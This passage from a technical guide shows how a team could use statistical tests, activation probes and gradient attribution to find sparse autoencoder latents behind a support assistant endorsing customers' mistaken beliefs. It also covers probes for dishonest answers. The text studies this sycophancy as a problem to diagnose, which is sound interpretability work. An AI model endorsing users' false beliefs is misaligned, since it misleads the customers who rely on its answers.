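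Shuffling also shows how much the number of false findings can vary. An average of 20 latents enriched by chance per shuffle could mean about 20 every time, or none in most shuffles and hundreds in a few. If the team finds 60 enriched latents that all represent polite phrasing, a single coincidence may explain all of them.

The shuffles have to match how the team collected its outputs. If each comparison output is another answer to the same message as a flagged output, the team should only swap labels within each pair, which allows 4,096 arrangements instead of about 2.7 million. Fisher's test also ignores the pairs. If latent 14,702 fires in both answers of one pair and only in the flagged answer of eight others, its paired p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. If it instead fires in nine flagged answers and one comparison answer, all from different pairs, the p-value is 0.011. If one customer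 produced four of the flagged outputs, the labels on those four should move together. And if most of the flagged outputs are about deleted files and most of the comparison outputs aren't, latents for file deletion will still stand out however many shuffles the team runs, because their association with the flags is real.

### Testing groups of related latents

A behaviour may be spread over many latents, none of which stands out. The dictionary might have separate latents for saying "exactly", for confirming a company policy and for reassuring a worried customer. If each fires in five flagged outputs and one comparison output, its p-value is 0.08, which is weak evidence on its own. Geneticists have the same difficulty when a disease slightly changes the activity of many related genes, so they test whole sets of genes together.

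Before looking at the flagged outputs, the team could use the latents' descriptions to pick out 40 that represent some form of agreement. If it then ranks all latents by enrichment and finds four of the 40 in the top 100, it can apply Fisher's test again, this time counting latents instead of outputs. The table now sorts latents by whether they are in the group and whether they are in the top 100.

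The p-value depends heavily on the background, which is the full list of latents that could have appeared in the top 100. If the team uses the 8,000 active latents as the background, and all 40 latents are among them, it would expect 0.5 of the 40 in the top 100 by chance, and the p-value is about 0.0015. If it uses the whole dictionary, it would expect only 0.12, and the p-value falls to about 0.000007. The second p-value is over 200 times smaller, but the evidence is no stronger, because the other 24,768 latents never fired and so could not have reached the top 100.

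Geneticists make this mistake often. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 186 articles in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*. They found that 95% of the analyses using this kind of test had no appropriate background or didn't describe one, and that 43% of all analyses didn't correct for multiple tests. They also reanalysed seven datasets with every known gene as the background. The results were on average only 44% similar to those from the genes that the experiment could detect, which were about 38% of all genes. Only 24% of the support team's latents are active, so the team has even more reason to be careful. The gene-testing program *paraORA* requires a background list and removes genes outside it from both the group and the selected list, and the team should do the same with latents.

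#### What the group test assumes

Even with the right background, the p-value may not mean what the team thinks it does. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses, meaning the assumptions that a test tries to reject. In the team's terms they are:

- **Competitive:** latents in the group are associated with the flags no more often than latents outside it.
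- **Self-contained:** no latent in the group is associated with the flags.

Counting how many of the group's latents are in the top 100 tests the competitive hypothesis, but it treats the latents as the random sample, as though the team had drawn 8,000 of them independently. A small p-value would then suggest that the team would see the same pattern with new latents and the same 24 outputs. The team wants to know whether the pattern would hold for these latents on new outputs, and its sample size for that question is 24.

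Correlation makes this error worse. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated two groups of 10 people, with 10,000 genes in 100 sets and no real difference between the groups. At a nominal error rate of 0.1%, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 0.06% of the time when the genes were independent, 0.7% of the time when genes in the same set had a correlation of 0.3, and 4.9% of the time when that correlation was 0.5.

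Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, found that much weaker correlation can still inflate error rates. They gave 100 genes in a set a correlation of just 0.05, again with no real differences, and four existing tests with a nominal error rate of 1% had actual error rates of 24% to 28%. The results likely differ because Goeman and Bühlmann counted genes that changed in either direction, while Wu and Smyth averaged signed changes, so small shared changes added up. The team's top 100 contains only latents that lean towards the flagged outputs, so Wu and Smyth's simulation is probably the more relevant warning.

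The reason is that correlated latents provide less independent information. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the factor by which correlation increases the variance of a group's average, for $m$ members with average correlation $\bar\rho$:

$$\text{VIF} = 1 + (m-1)\bar\rho$$

For 100 genes with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. For the team's 40 latents at the same correlation, it would be 2.95, so the group's average would be about 1.7 times as uncertain as the independent calculation assumes. Wu and Smyth built this factor into their own test, CAMERA, whose actual error rate was 0.9% at a nominal 1%. The correction can also make the test miss true findings. In *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias*, CAMERA removed the false result from all seven datasets but lost the true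 result in two.

CAMERA assumes roughly normal measurements, so it doesn't suit latents the team has recorded only as fired or not fired. Shuffling the output labels is more practical. After each shuffle, the team ranks the latents again and counts how many of the 40 are in the new top 100. The p-value is the share of shuffles with four or more. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that shuffling works poorly with about seven or fewer samples in each group, so 12 in each should be workable.

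Goeman and Bühlmann point out that every shuffle breaks the association between the labels and all latents, including those outside the group, so this version no longer tests the competitive hypothesis cleanly. They prefer a self-contained test, which uses only the latents in the group. The team would choose a cut-off such as 0.05, count the latents in the group with p-values below it, and compare that count with those from shuffled labels.

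Self-contained tests generally detect more associations, which can be a problem. If the comparison outputs came from the old version, the update may have changed so many latents that nearly every group passes. The self-contained test is still better for deciding whether agreement latents are associated with the flags at all. The number of each group's latents in the top 100 is then useful for ranking the groups that pass.

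### Knockoffs

All the tests so far check whether a latent, or a group of latents, is associated with the flags. A latent may pass only because it tends to fire alongside another that predicts the flags. Model-X knockoffs test whether each latent adds information about the flags that the others don't provide. The method builds a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each latent without using the flags. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do. If a latent adds no information of its own, a model that predicts the flags should be equally likely to give more weight to the latent or to its copy.

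Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. The SAE had 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. A logistic regression then predicted the labels from the 512 latents and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Each latent's score was the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

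$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Among latents with no information of their own, large negative scores should be as common as large positive ones. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those above $t$ are false. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies:

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar set $q$ to 0.1 and selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

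The numerator of this fraction is at least 1, so at a rate of 10% the method selects either no latents or at least 10. That makes it a poor fit for a behaviour that depends on two or three latents, even if the evidence for them is strong.

The method also needs more examples than latents, at least in the form Enkhbayar used, because building the copies requires estimating the correlations between all the latents. If there are fewer examples than latents, some latents look like exact combinations of others. The only copies that preserve those relationships are identical to the originals, so the regression can't distinguish between them. Enkhbayar cut the dictionary to 512 latents for this reason and acknowledges that the cut may have removed rare but important ones. The support team could estimate the correlations from thousands of ordinary answers, since this step doesn't need flags, but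 it would still have only 24 labelled outputs for comparing the latents with their copies.

Enkhbayar concludes that the 25% of latents the method selected are genuine and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because controlling the false discovery rate limits mistakes among the selected latents but not the number of real ones the method misses. An informative latent can miss the threshold because 4,096 sentences were too few or because another latent carries the same information.

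A few near-duplicate latents could weaken the test for all 512. Enkhbayar used a single setting to control how far every copy could differ from its original, and the most redundant combination of latents determined that setting.

Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading patterns, although under this method unrelated latents should get negative scores about as often as positive ones. The 10% rate for the selected latents is only approximate, because the copies were drawn from a normal distribution, which poorly imitates a latent that is exactly zero on most sentences. The copies are also random, and Enkhbayar reports only one set. Another set would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

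## How many flagged outputs are enough?

Latent 14,702 fires in nine of the support team's 12 flagged outputs and one of the 12 comparison outputs, but it doesn't pass any test that covers the whole dictionary. It may still matter, because with 24 outputs the tests miss most latents that really fire more often when the assistant endorses a mistaken belief. The number of outputs the team needs depends on the size of the dictionary, how often the latent fires in each group, how much the outputs repeat one another and how many comparison outputs the team can get.

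### The best result a design can give

The team can work out in advance the smallest p-value its outputs could produce. With $n$ flagged and $n$ comparison outputs, the most uneven result is a latent that fires in every flagged output and no comparison output. Only one of the ways to pick $n$ outputs from $2n$ gives this result, so:

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

To pass a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, the smallest possible p-value must be no more than 0.05 divided by the number of latents. With 32,768 latents, this requires at least 655,360 ways to assign the outputs to the two groups. The minimum is therefore 11 outputs per group, which gives 705,432 ways, because 10 per group gives only 184,756. A dictionary of 2 million latents requires 40 million ways, but this raises the minimum only to 14 per group, since 13 gives about 10.4 million ways and 14 gives about 40.1 million.

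More examples are needed when they come as pairs of answers to the same message. The sign test uses only the pairs in which the latent fires in one answer and not the other. If the latent is unrelated to the flags, it is equally likely to fire in either answer, so the lowest possible p-value from $n$ such pairs is $1/2^n$. With a Bonferroni correction, the minimum is 20 pairs for 32,768 latents and 26 for 2 million. The support team's 12 pairs can't give a p-value below 1/4,096, which is low enough for at most 204 latents. OpenAI's sets of 35 and 148 pairs were both above the minimum for 2 million latents.

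These minimums assume the team looks only for latents that fire too often in the flagged outputs. If it also looks for latents that fire too rarely, each minimum goes up by one output per group or one pair.

### Leaving out latents that could never pass

Many latents can't reach the Bonferroni limit whichever outputs carry the flags. A latent that fires in $K$ of the team's 24 outputs, where $K$ is at most 12, has its lowest p-value when all $K$ of those outputs are flagged:

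$$\psi(K) = \frac{\binom{12}{K}}{\binom{24}{K}}$$

The minimum is 0.0069 for a latent that fires in six outputs, 0.00017 for nine and 0.000034 for 10. Above 12 firings, the values repeat in reverse order, so 14 firings give the same minimum as 10.

*Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains how Tarone's rule uses this. A latent that can never be significant can never be a false finding, so the correction doesn't have to count it. Removing such latents loosens the limit, which may bring some of them back within reach, so the team has to search for the right number:

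1. Calculate each latent's lowest possible p-value from its total number of firings.
2. Set $k$ to 1 and the limit to $0.05/k$.
3. Count the latents whose lowest possible p-value is within the limit.
4. Raise $k$ by one and repeat until the count is no larger than $k$.

Suppose 8,000 latents fire in at least one of the 24 outputs, but only 900 fire in 10 to 14 of the outputs. The search stops at $k = 900$, which gives a p-value limit of about 56 millionths. Bonferroni correction gives a limit of 6.3 millionths if it covers all 8,000 latents, and 1.5 millionths if it covers the whole dictionary. A latent that fires in 11 flagged outputs and one comparison output has a p-value of 54 millionths, so it passes only under Tarone's rule.

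The rule is valid because it uses only the total number of firings, which the team can count without looking at the flags. In data mining, this counting can be a problem, and *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) calls the direct search unfeasible when the candidates are all possible combinations of items. But a dictionary of 32,768 latents is small enough for the team to check every one.

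Tarone's rule can also let a paired comparison reach significance with fewer pairs. If only 150 latents fire in exactly one answer of each of the 12 pairs, the limit becomes 0.00033, and a latent that always fires in the flagged answer passes with a p-value of 0.00024. The minimum of 20 pairs therefore applies only to plain Bonferroni over the whole dictionary.

### What a realistic difference needs

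Few latents will separate the two groups perfectly. A more typical latent might fire in 60% of flagged outputs and 10% of comparison outputs. With 12 outputs per group, only a perfect split is significant after a Bonferroni correction over the whole dictionary, and the chance that this latent produces one is $0.6^{12} \times 0.9^{12}$, or about 1 in 1,600.

The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The usual normal approximation for the number of outputs per group is:

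$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the latent's firing rates in the two groups and $\bar p$ is their average. The Bonferroni limit for 32,768 latents corresponds to $z_\alpha = 4.67$ standard deviations, and 80% power corresponds to $z_\beta = 0.84$. For rates of 60% and 10%:

$$n = \left(\frac{4.67 \times 0.675 + 0.84 \times 0.574}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 53$$

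The approximation is accurate here, since exact probabilities also put the power of Fisher's test at about 80% with 53 outputs per group. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more outputs. If the latent fires in only 40% of flagged outputs, the team needs about 124 per group, and at 30% it needs about 240.

Wrong flags also raise the number of outputs needed. Suppose a fifth of the flagged outputs don't really show the behaviour, and the latent fires in those at the comparison group's rate of 10%. Its rate among all flagged outputs is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 50 points to 40, and the number needed rises from about 53 to about 77 per group. Having a second person read each flagged answer would probably be less work for the team than finding 24 more.

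### Using a large comparison set

Flagged outputs are scarce, but comparison outputs usually aren't. With $n$ flagged and $M$ comparison outputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/\binom{n+M}{n}$, so extra comparison outputs can partly make up for missing flagged ones. These are the numbers of comparison outputs at which a perfect split first passes Bonferroni:

| Flagged outputs | Comparison outputs for 32,768 latents | Comparison outputs for 2 million latents |
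|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,144 | 8,943 |
| 3 | 156 | 620 |
| 5 | 35 | 84 |
| 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 12 | 11 | 17 |

With several thousand comparison outputs, the team can treat a latent's base rate as known. If a latent fires in 1% of them and in all five flagged outputs, the probability of this by chance is $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion, which is well under the limit for either dictionary size. The probability of it firing in at least four of the five is 0.00000005, which passes for a dictionary of 32,768 latents but not for one of 2 million. For at least three, the probability is 0.0000099, which fails for both because it is more than six times the limit for the smaller dictionary.

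A large comparison set changes the result for latent 14,702. Suppose it fires in 10% of several thousand comparable answers. At that rate, the chance of it firing in nine or more of 12 flagged outputs is 0.00000017, well within the limit for the whole dictionary. For a latent that truly fires in 60% of flagged outputs and 10% of comparable answers, the large comparison set raises the chance of detection with 12 flagged outputs from 0.06% to about 23%. The team would need 21 flagged outputs for 80% power, compared with 53 in each of two equal groups.

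If the comparison set is ordinary traffic, a latent for file deletion could pass even more easily than latent 14,702. The team could avoid this by comparing outputs within each topic and combining the results. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) does this with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test and leaves out patterns that could never pass.

Extra comparison outputs also help when the aim is to detect a behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on model activations to recognise either spam or dishonest answers. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negative examples for spam or 340 for honesty, using one to 10 positive examples in each.

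The extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty across the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty. The spam probes' advantage didn't clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. A large comparison set therefore seems most useful when the team has about a dozen flagged outputs and expects new cases to resemble them.

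### When several outputs come from one prompt

All the figures so far treat each output as independent. Suppose the 12 flagged outputs are four answers to each of three messages. If a latent fires in one answer to a message, it will probably fire in the others too, because they share a subject and often a wording. With $m$ answers per message and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is:

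$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator has the same form as the variance factor for groups of correlated latents. For a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.5, so the 12 outputs carry about as much information as five independent ones. More answers to the same three messages would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 3 / 0.5 = 6. At four answers per message, the team would need about 133 outputs from 33 or 34 different messages to match 53 independent flagged outputs.

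The team can estimate the correlation from ordinary traffic by generating several answers to each of a few hundred messages and checking how often a latent fires in more than one answer to the same message. The loss is smaller if every message has both flagged and comparison answers, because the message then affects both groups. Even so, three messages are a poor basis for conclusions about other customers.

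### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The team could use its 24 outputs just to choose candidates, then test those candidates on fresh outputs. For 20 candidates, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025 instead of 0.0000015. The formula then gives about 23 outputs per group for the latent with rates of 60% and 10%, less than half the earlier number. Fisher's test is slightly strict in samples this small and would detect the latent about 75% of the time, so a few more outputs per group would be sensible.

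The latent must first make the shortlist. It is most likely to be active in about seven of the original flagged outputs and one of the comparison outputs, which gives a p-value of 0.014. As many as 109 of 8,000 unrelated latents could do as well by chance, so a list of the 20 most enriched latents would often leave it out. The team can also use other evidence to choose the shortlist, such as the latents' descriptions, because it will test the chosen latents on fresh outputs.

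Splitting the existing outputs in half would not work as well. That would leave six flagged and six comparison outputs for testing, where even a latent that separates the two groups perfectly has a p-value of 0.0011. This is low enough to pass when testing 20 candidates, but a latent with a single exception would fail. The fresh outputs should also come from new messages, because the latents for file deletion would pass again on more answers to the original 12.

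Guo and colleagues used separate data in this way when they studied SAE latents in four model-SAE pairs. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and estimated all intervention effects on another 1,755. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a correlation in the training data as weak evidence that a latent predicts something. They rate good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline, as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires checks for confounding and tests of whether the result generalises.

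#### Why the first estimate is too large

Fresh outputs also give a fairer estimate of the difference in firing rates. With 12 outputs per group, a latent passes the whole-dictionary limit only if it fires in every flagged output and no comparison output, so the estimated difference is always 100 points. If the latent's true rates are 60% and 10%, that estimate is 50 points too high. In 12 fresh outputs of each kind, it would fire in about seven flagged outputs and one comparison output.

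Less strict selection causes the same problem. Suppose 8,000 unrelated latents each fire in 12 of the 24 outputs. By chance, about 13 of them would fire in at least 10 flagged outputs and at most 2 of the others. A team that picked these 13 would see an average difference in firing rate of at least 67 percentage points in the original outputs and about zero in fresh ones. The original estimates are too large because the team selected latents partly for chance differences, which don't carry over to new data.

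A fresh estimate can still be imprecise. With 23 flagged outputs, a measured firing rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. The firing rate also measures only an association. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent their statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

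#### Testing groups instead of single latents

Grouping related latents can also reduce the number of outputs needed. Suppose each of four agreement latents fires in 20% of flagged outputs and 2.5% of comparison outputs, and no two of them fire together. Finding any one of them in the full dictionary would take about 196 flagged outputs and 196 comparison outputs.

The team can count the four latents as one group that fires whenever any member does. This group fires in 80% of flagged outputs and 10% of comparison outputs. If the team has also sorted the whole dictionary into 2,000 groups, the Bonferroni limit rises to 0.000025, and about 22 flagged and 22 comparison outputs are enough. Most of the gain comes from combining the four latents' firings. For a single latent that fires in 60% of flagged outputs and 10% of comparison outputs, the looser limit alone would reduce the number needed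 of each only from 53 to 42. The team could form the groups in advance from how often latents fire together in ordinary traffic. If it groups unrelated latents together, their random firings may hide a real difference in one of them.

### Generating more flagged outputs

The quickest way to get more flagged outputs is to run the flagged messages through the new version again. Because the support assistant endorses 60% of mistaken beliefs, going from 12 flagged outputs to 53 would take only about 68 new answers.

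Rarer behaviours require much more reading. If the model shows the behaviour in 2% of answers, a person would have to read 50 answers on average to find each new flagged output, and about 2,050 to find 41. At a minute per answer, that would take about 34 hours. The number also varies by chance. A set of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing no examples, and the team would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of at least one.

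An automated grader reduces the reading but can add many wrong flags. If 200 of 10,000 answers are real cases, a grader that catches them all but also flags 2% of the harmless answers would add 196 wrong flags, so about half its flags would be wrong. For the latent with rates of 60% and 10%, that raises the number needed per group from about 53 to about 167. A person should therefore check the grader's flags, which here means reading about 400 answers instead of 10,000.

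Resampling can't fully replace new messages. If answers to the same message have a correlation of 0.5, 53 outputs from the original 12 messages give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and more answers to those messages can't raise that above 24. The team also needs messages from other customers, or ones it writes itself about other mistaken beliefs.

A language model could write some of these. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o mini to write new spam emails based on one to 10 real ones. Doubling the set this way improved their best probes about as much as doubling the number of real examples. When they made the set 10 or 20 times larger, the probes did worse on average, although those that used SAE latents kept improving. Some of the generated emails were very similar. The flagged outputs have to come from the model under investigation, so the support team should use a second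 model only to write customer messages and let the new version answer them.

### Do latents help a classifier learn from few examples?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a dictionary of interpretable latents can make up for scarce data. A classifier that already has a latent for agreement, for example, might need fewer examples than one that has to learn agreement from raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

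They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps practitioners. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They varied the number of training examples from two to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings, although they were chosen for as many as 40 tasks.

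For mislabelled data, they couldn't rely on validation labels to choose a method, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better on average when they flipped up to half the training labels. They found an exception in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, this one latent was more accurate than a probe using 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression also picked out wrongly labelled sentences, so the team wouldn't need an SAE to check its flags this way.

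Another of their latents shows why a result from a few similar outputs may not generalise. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but in French its AUC was 0.64 and it didn't fire on the French translation at all. If all 12 flagged customers had written in English, an agreement latent could fail in the same way for customers who write in French.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached a more favourable result with GPT-4o. Probes using each latent's maximum activation across a text beat probes on raw activations. With extra computation available, they got more from limited data by asking the model about the category, such as harassment, and then training a probe on the resulting raw activations.

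Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried taking maximums. Their SAE probes then beat a final-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters, but warn against attributing every disagreement to it, because the studies also used different models, data and classifiers.

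Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that these negative results concern known concepts, such as spam, which a researcher can name in advance and train a classifier to detect. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline, because the dictionary supplies a list of candidates. The support team is closer to this second case, since it doesn't know which internal feature is responsible. However, it still has to correct for testing every candidate, so it needs just as many flagged outputs.

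### Five transcripts of a model switching languages

Investigators can learn something from very few outputs if they ask a narrow question. Anthropic did this when studying early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

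Anthropic examined this message with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. On the word "next", early in the message, the oracle described the text as opening with Russian. An SAE latent for Russia began firing on the same word. The message contained no direct sign that the user spoke Russian.

Anthropic then ran the oracle on every token of five transcripts, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched its descriptions for language-related keywords. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply more often than other languages, and did so well before the model began writing in it.

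Five transcripts are reasonable evidence for this narrow claim. If the oracle's most frequent language were equally likely to be any of the five languages, the chance of it matching all five replies would be 1 in 3,125. Anthropic asked one question about each transcript, so it didn't need to correct for comparisons across thousands of latents. The main weakness is that all five results depend on the same oracle, which may be guessing the language from the text, much as the model itself could. The SAE evidence comes only from the Russian transcript.

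The transcripts don't show that the model switched languages because it had inferred the user's native language. It may often make similar inferences and still answer in English. To check, Anthropic would need comparable messages that the model answered in English, and it reported none for this case. With five switches and 35 such messages, a latent that separated the two groups perfectly would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. The latent for Russia probably wouldn't separate them, because it would have to fire before the Korean and Spanish replies too. A latent for users who aren't native English speakers would be a better candidate.

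## Which features made the model produce the flagged outputs?

Ablating latent 20,377, the latent for requests for confirmation, cuts endorsements from 60% to 25%, but the team can't find it with an enrichment test on answers to the same messages. To find latents like it, they have to estimate how much each latent raised the probability of the flagged text.

### From exact ablation to a gradient

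The direct method is to ablate one latent at a time and see how much less likely the flagged text becomes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing start from this definition. Take a prompt and a completion, meaning the text that the model wrote in reply. The log-loss $L$ is minus the logarithm of the completion's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely completion. At prompt token $t$, the projection $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation $a_t$ points along the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$. Mean ablation replaces this projection with its average over a large range of prompts, $\bar a \cdot d_i$. If $L^{\text{abl}}_{i,t}$ is the loss after that replacement, the effect of the ablation is:

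$$\text{effect}_{i,t} = L^{\text{abl}}_{i,t} - L$$

If ablating a latent raises the loss on a completion, the latent had been making that completion more likely. But exact ablation requires a separate run of the model for each latent on each completion. With 148 pairs of completions and a dictionary of 2 million latents, that would take 592 million runs, even if each run ablated the latent on all the prompt's tokens at once.

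Attribution replaces the exact change with a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the loss changes along a straight line. The gradient $g_t$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to the activation, and the slope along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$. Ablation moves the projection by $-(a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i$. Multiplying the slope by the distance gives the attribution:

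$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients during training) give $g_t$ for every token in an answer, and the remaining calculation is multiplication. For 12 flagged and 12 comparison answers, the support team needs 24 passes in each direction instead of 786,432 forward passes.

Suppose latent 20,377 has an average projection of 1, but a projection of 4 on the word "right" in one customer's message. The gradient along its direction is −0.2, so raising the projection by 1 would lower the flagged answer's loss by about 0.2. The attribution is −(−0.2) × (4 − 1) = 0.6. Ablating the latent on this token would therefore raise the loss by about 0.6 and multiply the flagged answer's probability by $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55.

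A latent with a much steeper gradient of −2 would score zero if its projection were at its average. Boosting it could make the flagged answer more likely, but it played no part in producing that answer. Ranking by gradient alone would still put it first. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares the two rankings in vision models. Steering with the features ranked by gradient alone gave larger responses at small strengths, but these levelled off sooner and were less selective. Many of those features were largely absent from the image.

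Attribution can also identify a latent that is less active than usual. Suppose the latent that normally fires before a correction has a projection of 0 at the end of the customer's message, where its average is 1, and its gradient for the flagged answer is +0.3. Its attribution is −0.3 × (0 − 1) = 0.3. Raising its projection to the average would make the flagged answer less likely.

The formula uses the projection instead of the strength that the encoder computes for the latent, so a latent can receive attribution without firing. In the toy plane with three directions, agreement at strength 2 gives a projection of −1 on the apology direction, although the apology latent is off. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking gradients with respect to the latents' strengths. It also scores the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If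 this remainder has a large attribution, the support team should suspect that part of the cause lies outside its dictionary.

### Comparing two answers to the same message

The probability of a flagged answer depends on many things besides the unwanted behaviour, such as the answer's topic and language. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore also calculate attribution for a completion of the same prompt without the behaviour, and subtract it from the flagged answer's attribution. Suppose the gradient along latent 20,377 is +0.05 for an answer that corrects the customer. The latent's attribution for that answer is −0.05 × 3 = −0.15, and the attribution difference is 0.6 − (−0.15) = 0.75.

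Because the activations on a shared prompt are identical, the distance from the average is the same for both completions, $C$ and $C'$. Only the gradients differ:

$$\delta^{C}_{i,t}-\delta^{C'}_{i,t} = -\big((g^{C}_t-g^{C'}_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

For latent 20,377 this is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 again. The attribution difference measures how strongly a feature in the prompt makes the model favour one answer over the other. A latent for file deletion might be 6 above its average and have a gradient of −0.3 for both answers, because both mention files. Its score is 1.8 for each answer, so its attribution difference is zero.

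The score can also be converted to a change in odds. If latent 20,377 scored another 0.75 on the question mark, and other pairs of answers behaved like this one, ablating it on both tokens would divide the odds of an endorsement by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. That would lower endorsements from 60% to 25%, the same drop the team found by ablation.

The method misses features that become active only while the model writes its answer. Latent 14,702 seems to represent telling customers that they have understood correctly. It fires in the answers but stays near its average on the customer's message, so its attribution is near zero however much it matters later. To catch such features, the team could treat the opening of an answer as part of the prompt. If a flagged answer begins "Thanks for checking! Once you cancel," the team can sample several continuations and compare one that says the files are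 deleted with one that says they remain. The attribution then includes latents that became active during those opening words.

The team should sample those continuations from the new version instead of writing them by hand. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model itself produced, since attribution is meant to estimate what caused the text. The old version's answers are useful as comparison outputs for counting which latents fire, but they may be less suitable for attribution because the new version might never have written them.

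#### Averaging the scores

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution difference over the prompt's tokens and then over pairs. Averaging over tokens gives long messages less weight. For example, a total score of 1.5 for latent 20,377 averages to 0.0375 in a message of 40 tokens and 0.0075 in one of 200. When their texts don't follow a template, Marks and colleagues sum over tokens instead, which is probably better for customers' messages.

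An average over pairs can also hide an outlier. A latent that scores 6 in one pair and zero in the other 11 averages 0.5, so it ranks above one that scores 0.4 in all 12. The second is a more plausible cause of a repeated behaviour, so the team should look at the individual scores too.

More flagged outputs are needed even when scores are consistent, because a few of the 32,768 latents could score above zero in all 12 pairs by luck. Each score still describes the model's computation on that pair, but it may not apply to the next customer's message.

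### When the straight line is a poor guide

The approximation works only if the slope stays roughly constant between the latent's current value and its average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual exception, saturation, in which the slope is near zero at the current point although a larger change would have an effect. Suppose a latent with projection $p$ lowers the loss of a flagged answer by:

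$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(p-2)}}$$

This S-shaped curve rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as $p$ passes 2. At a projection of 4, the curve is nearly flat, so the attribution is only 0.004, even though moving the projection to its average of 1 would raise the loss by 0.98. The attribution can also be too large. At a projection of 2, where the curve is steepest, the attribution is 1.0 but the true change is 0.48.

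Integrated gradients fix this by using the mean slope at several points between the current value and the average. Marks and colleagues use ten points. For the saturated latent, this gives an estimate of 0.99. The result still depends on the baseline and path. For latent 20,377, an average taken from support conversations, where requests for confirmation are common, might be 3 instead of 1. The plain attribution would then fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

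Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the compute needed for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. The support team would need far less, because it is examining one layer. Marks and colleagues point out that units that don't feed into one another can share the same passes, so ten steps for each of the 24 answers would take 240 forward and 240 backward passes.

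#### Correcting for curvature

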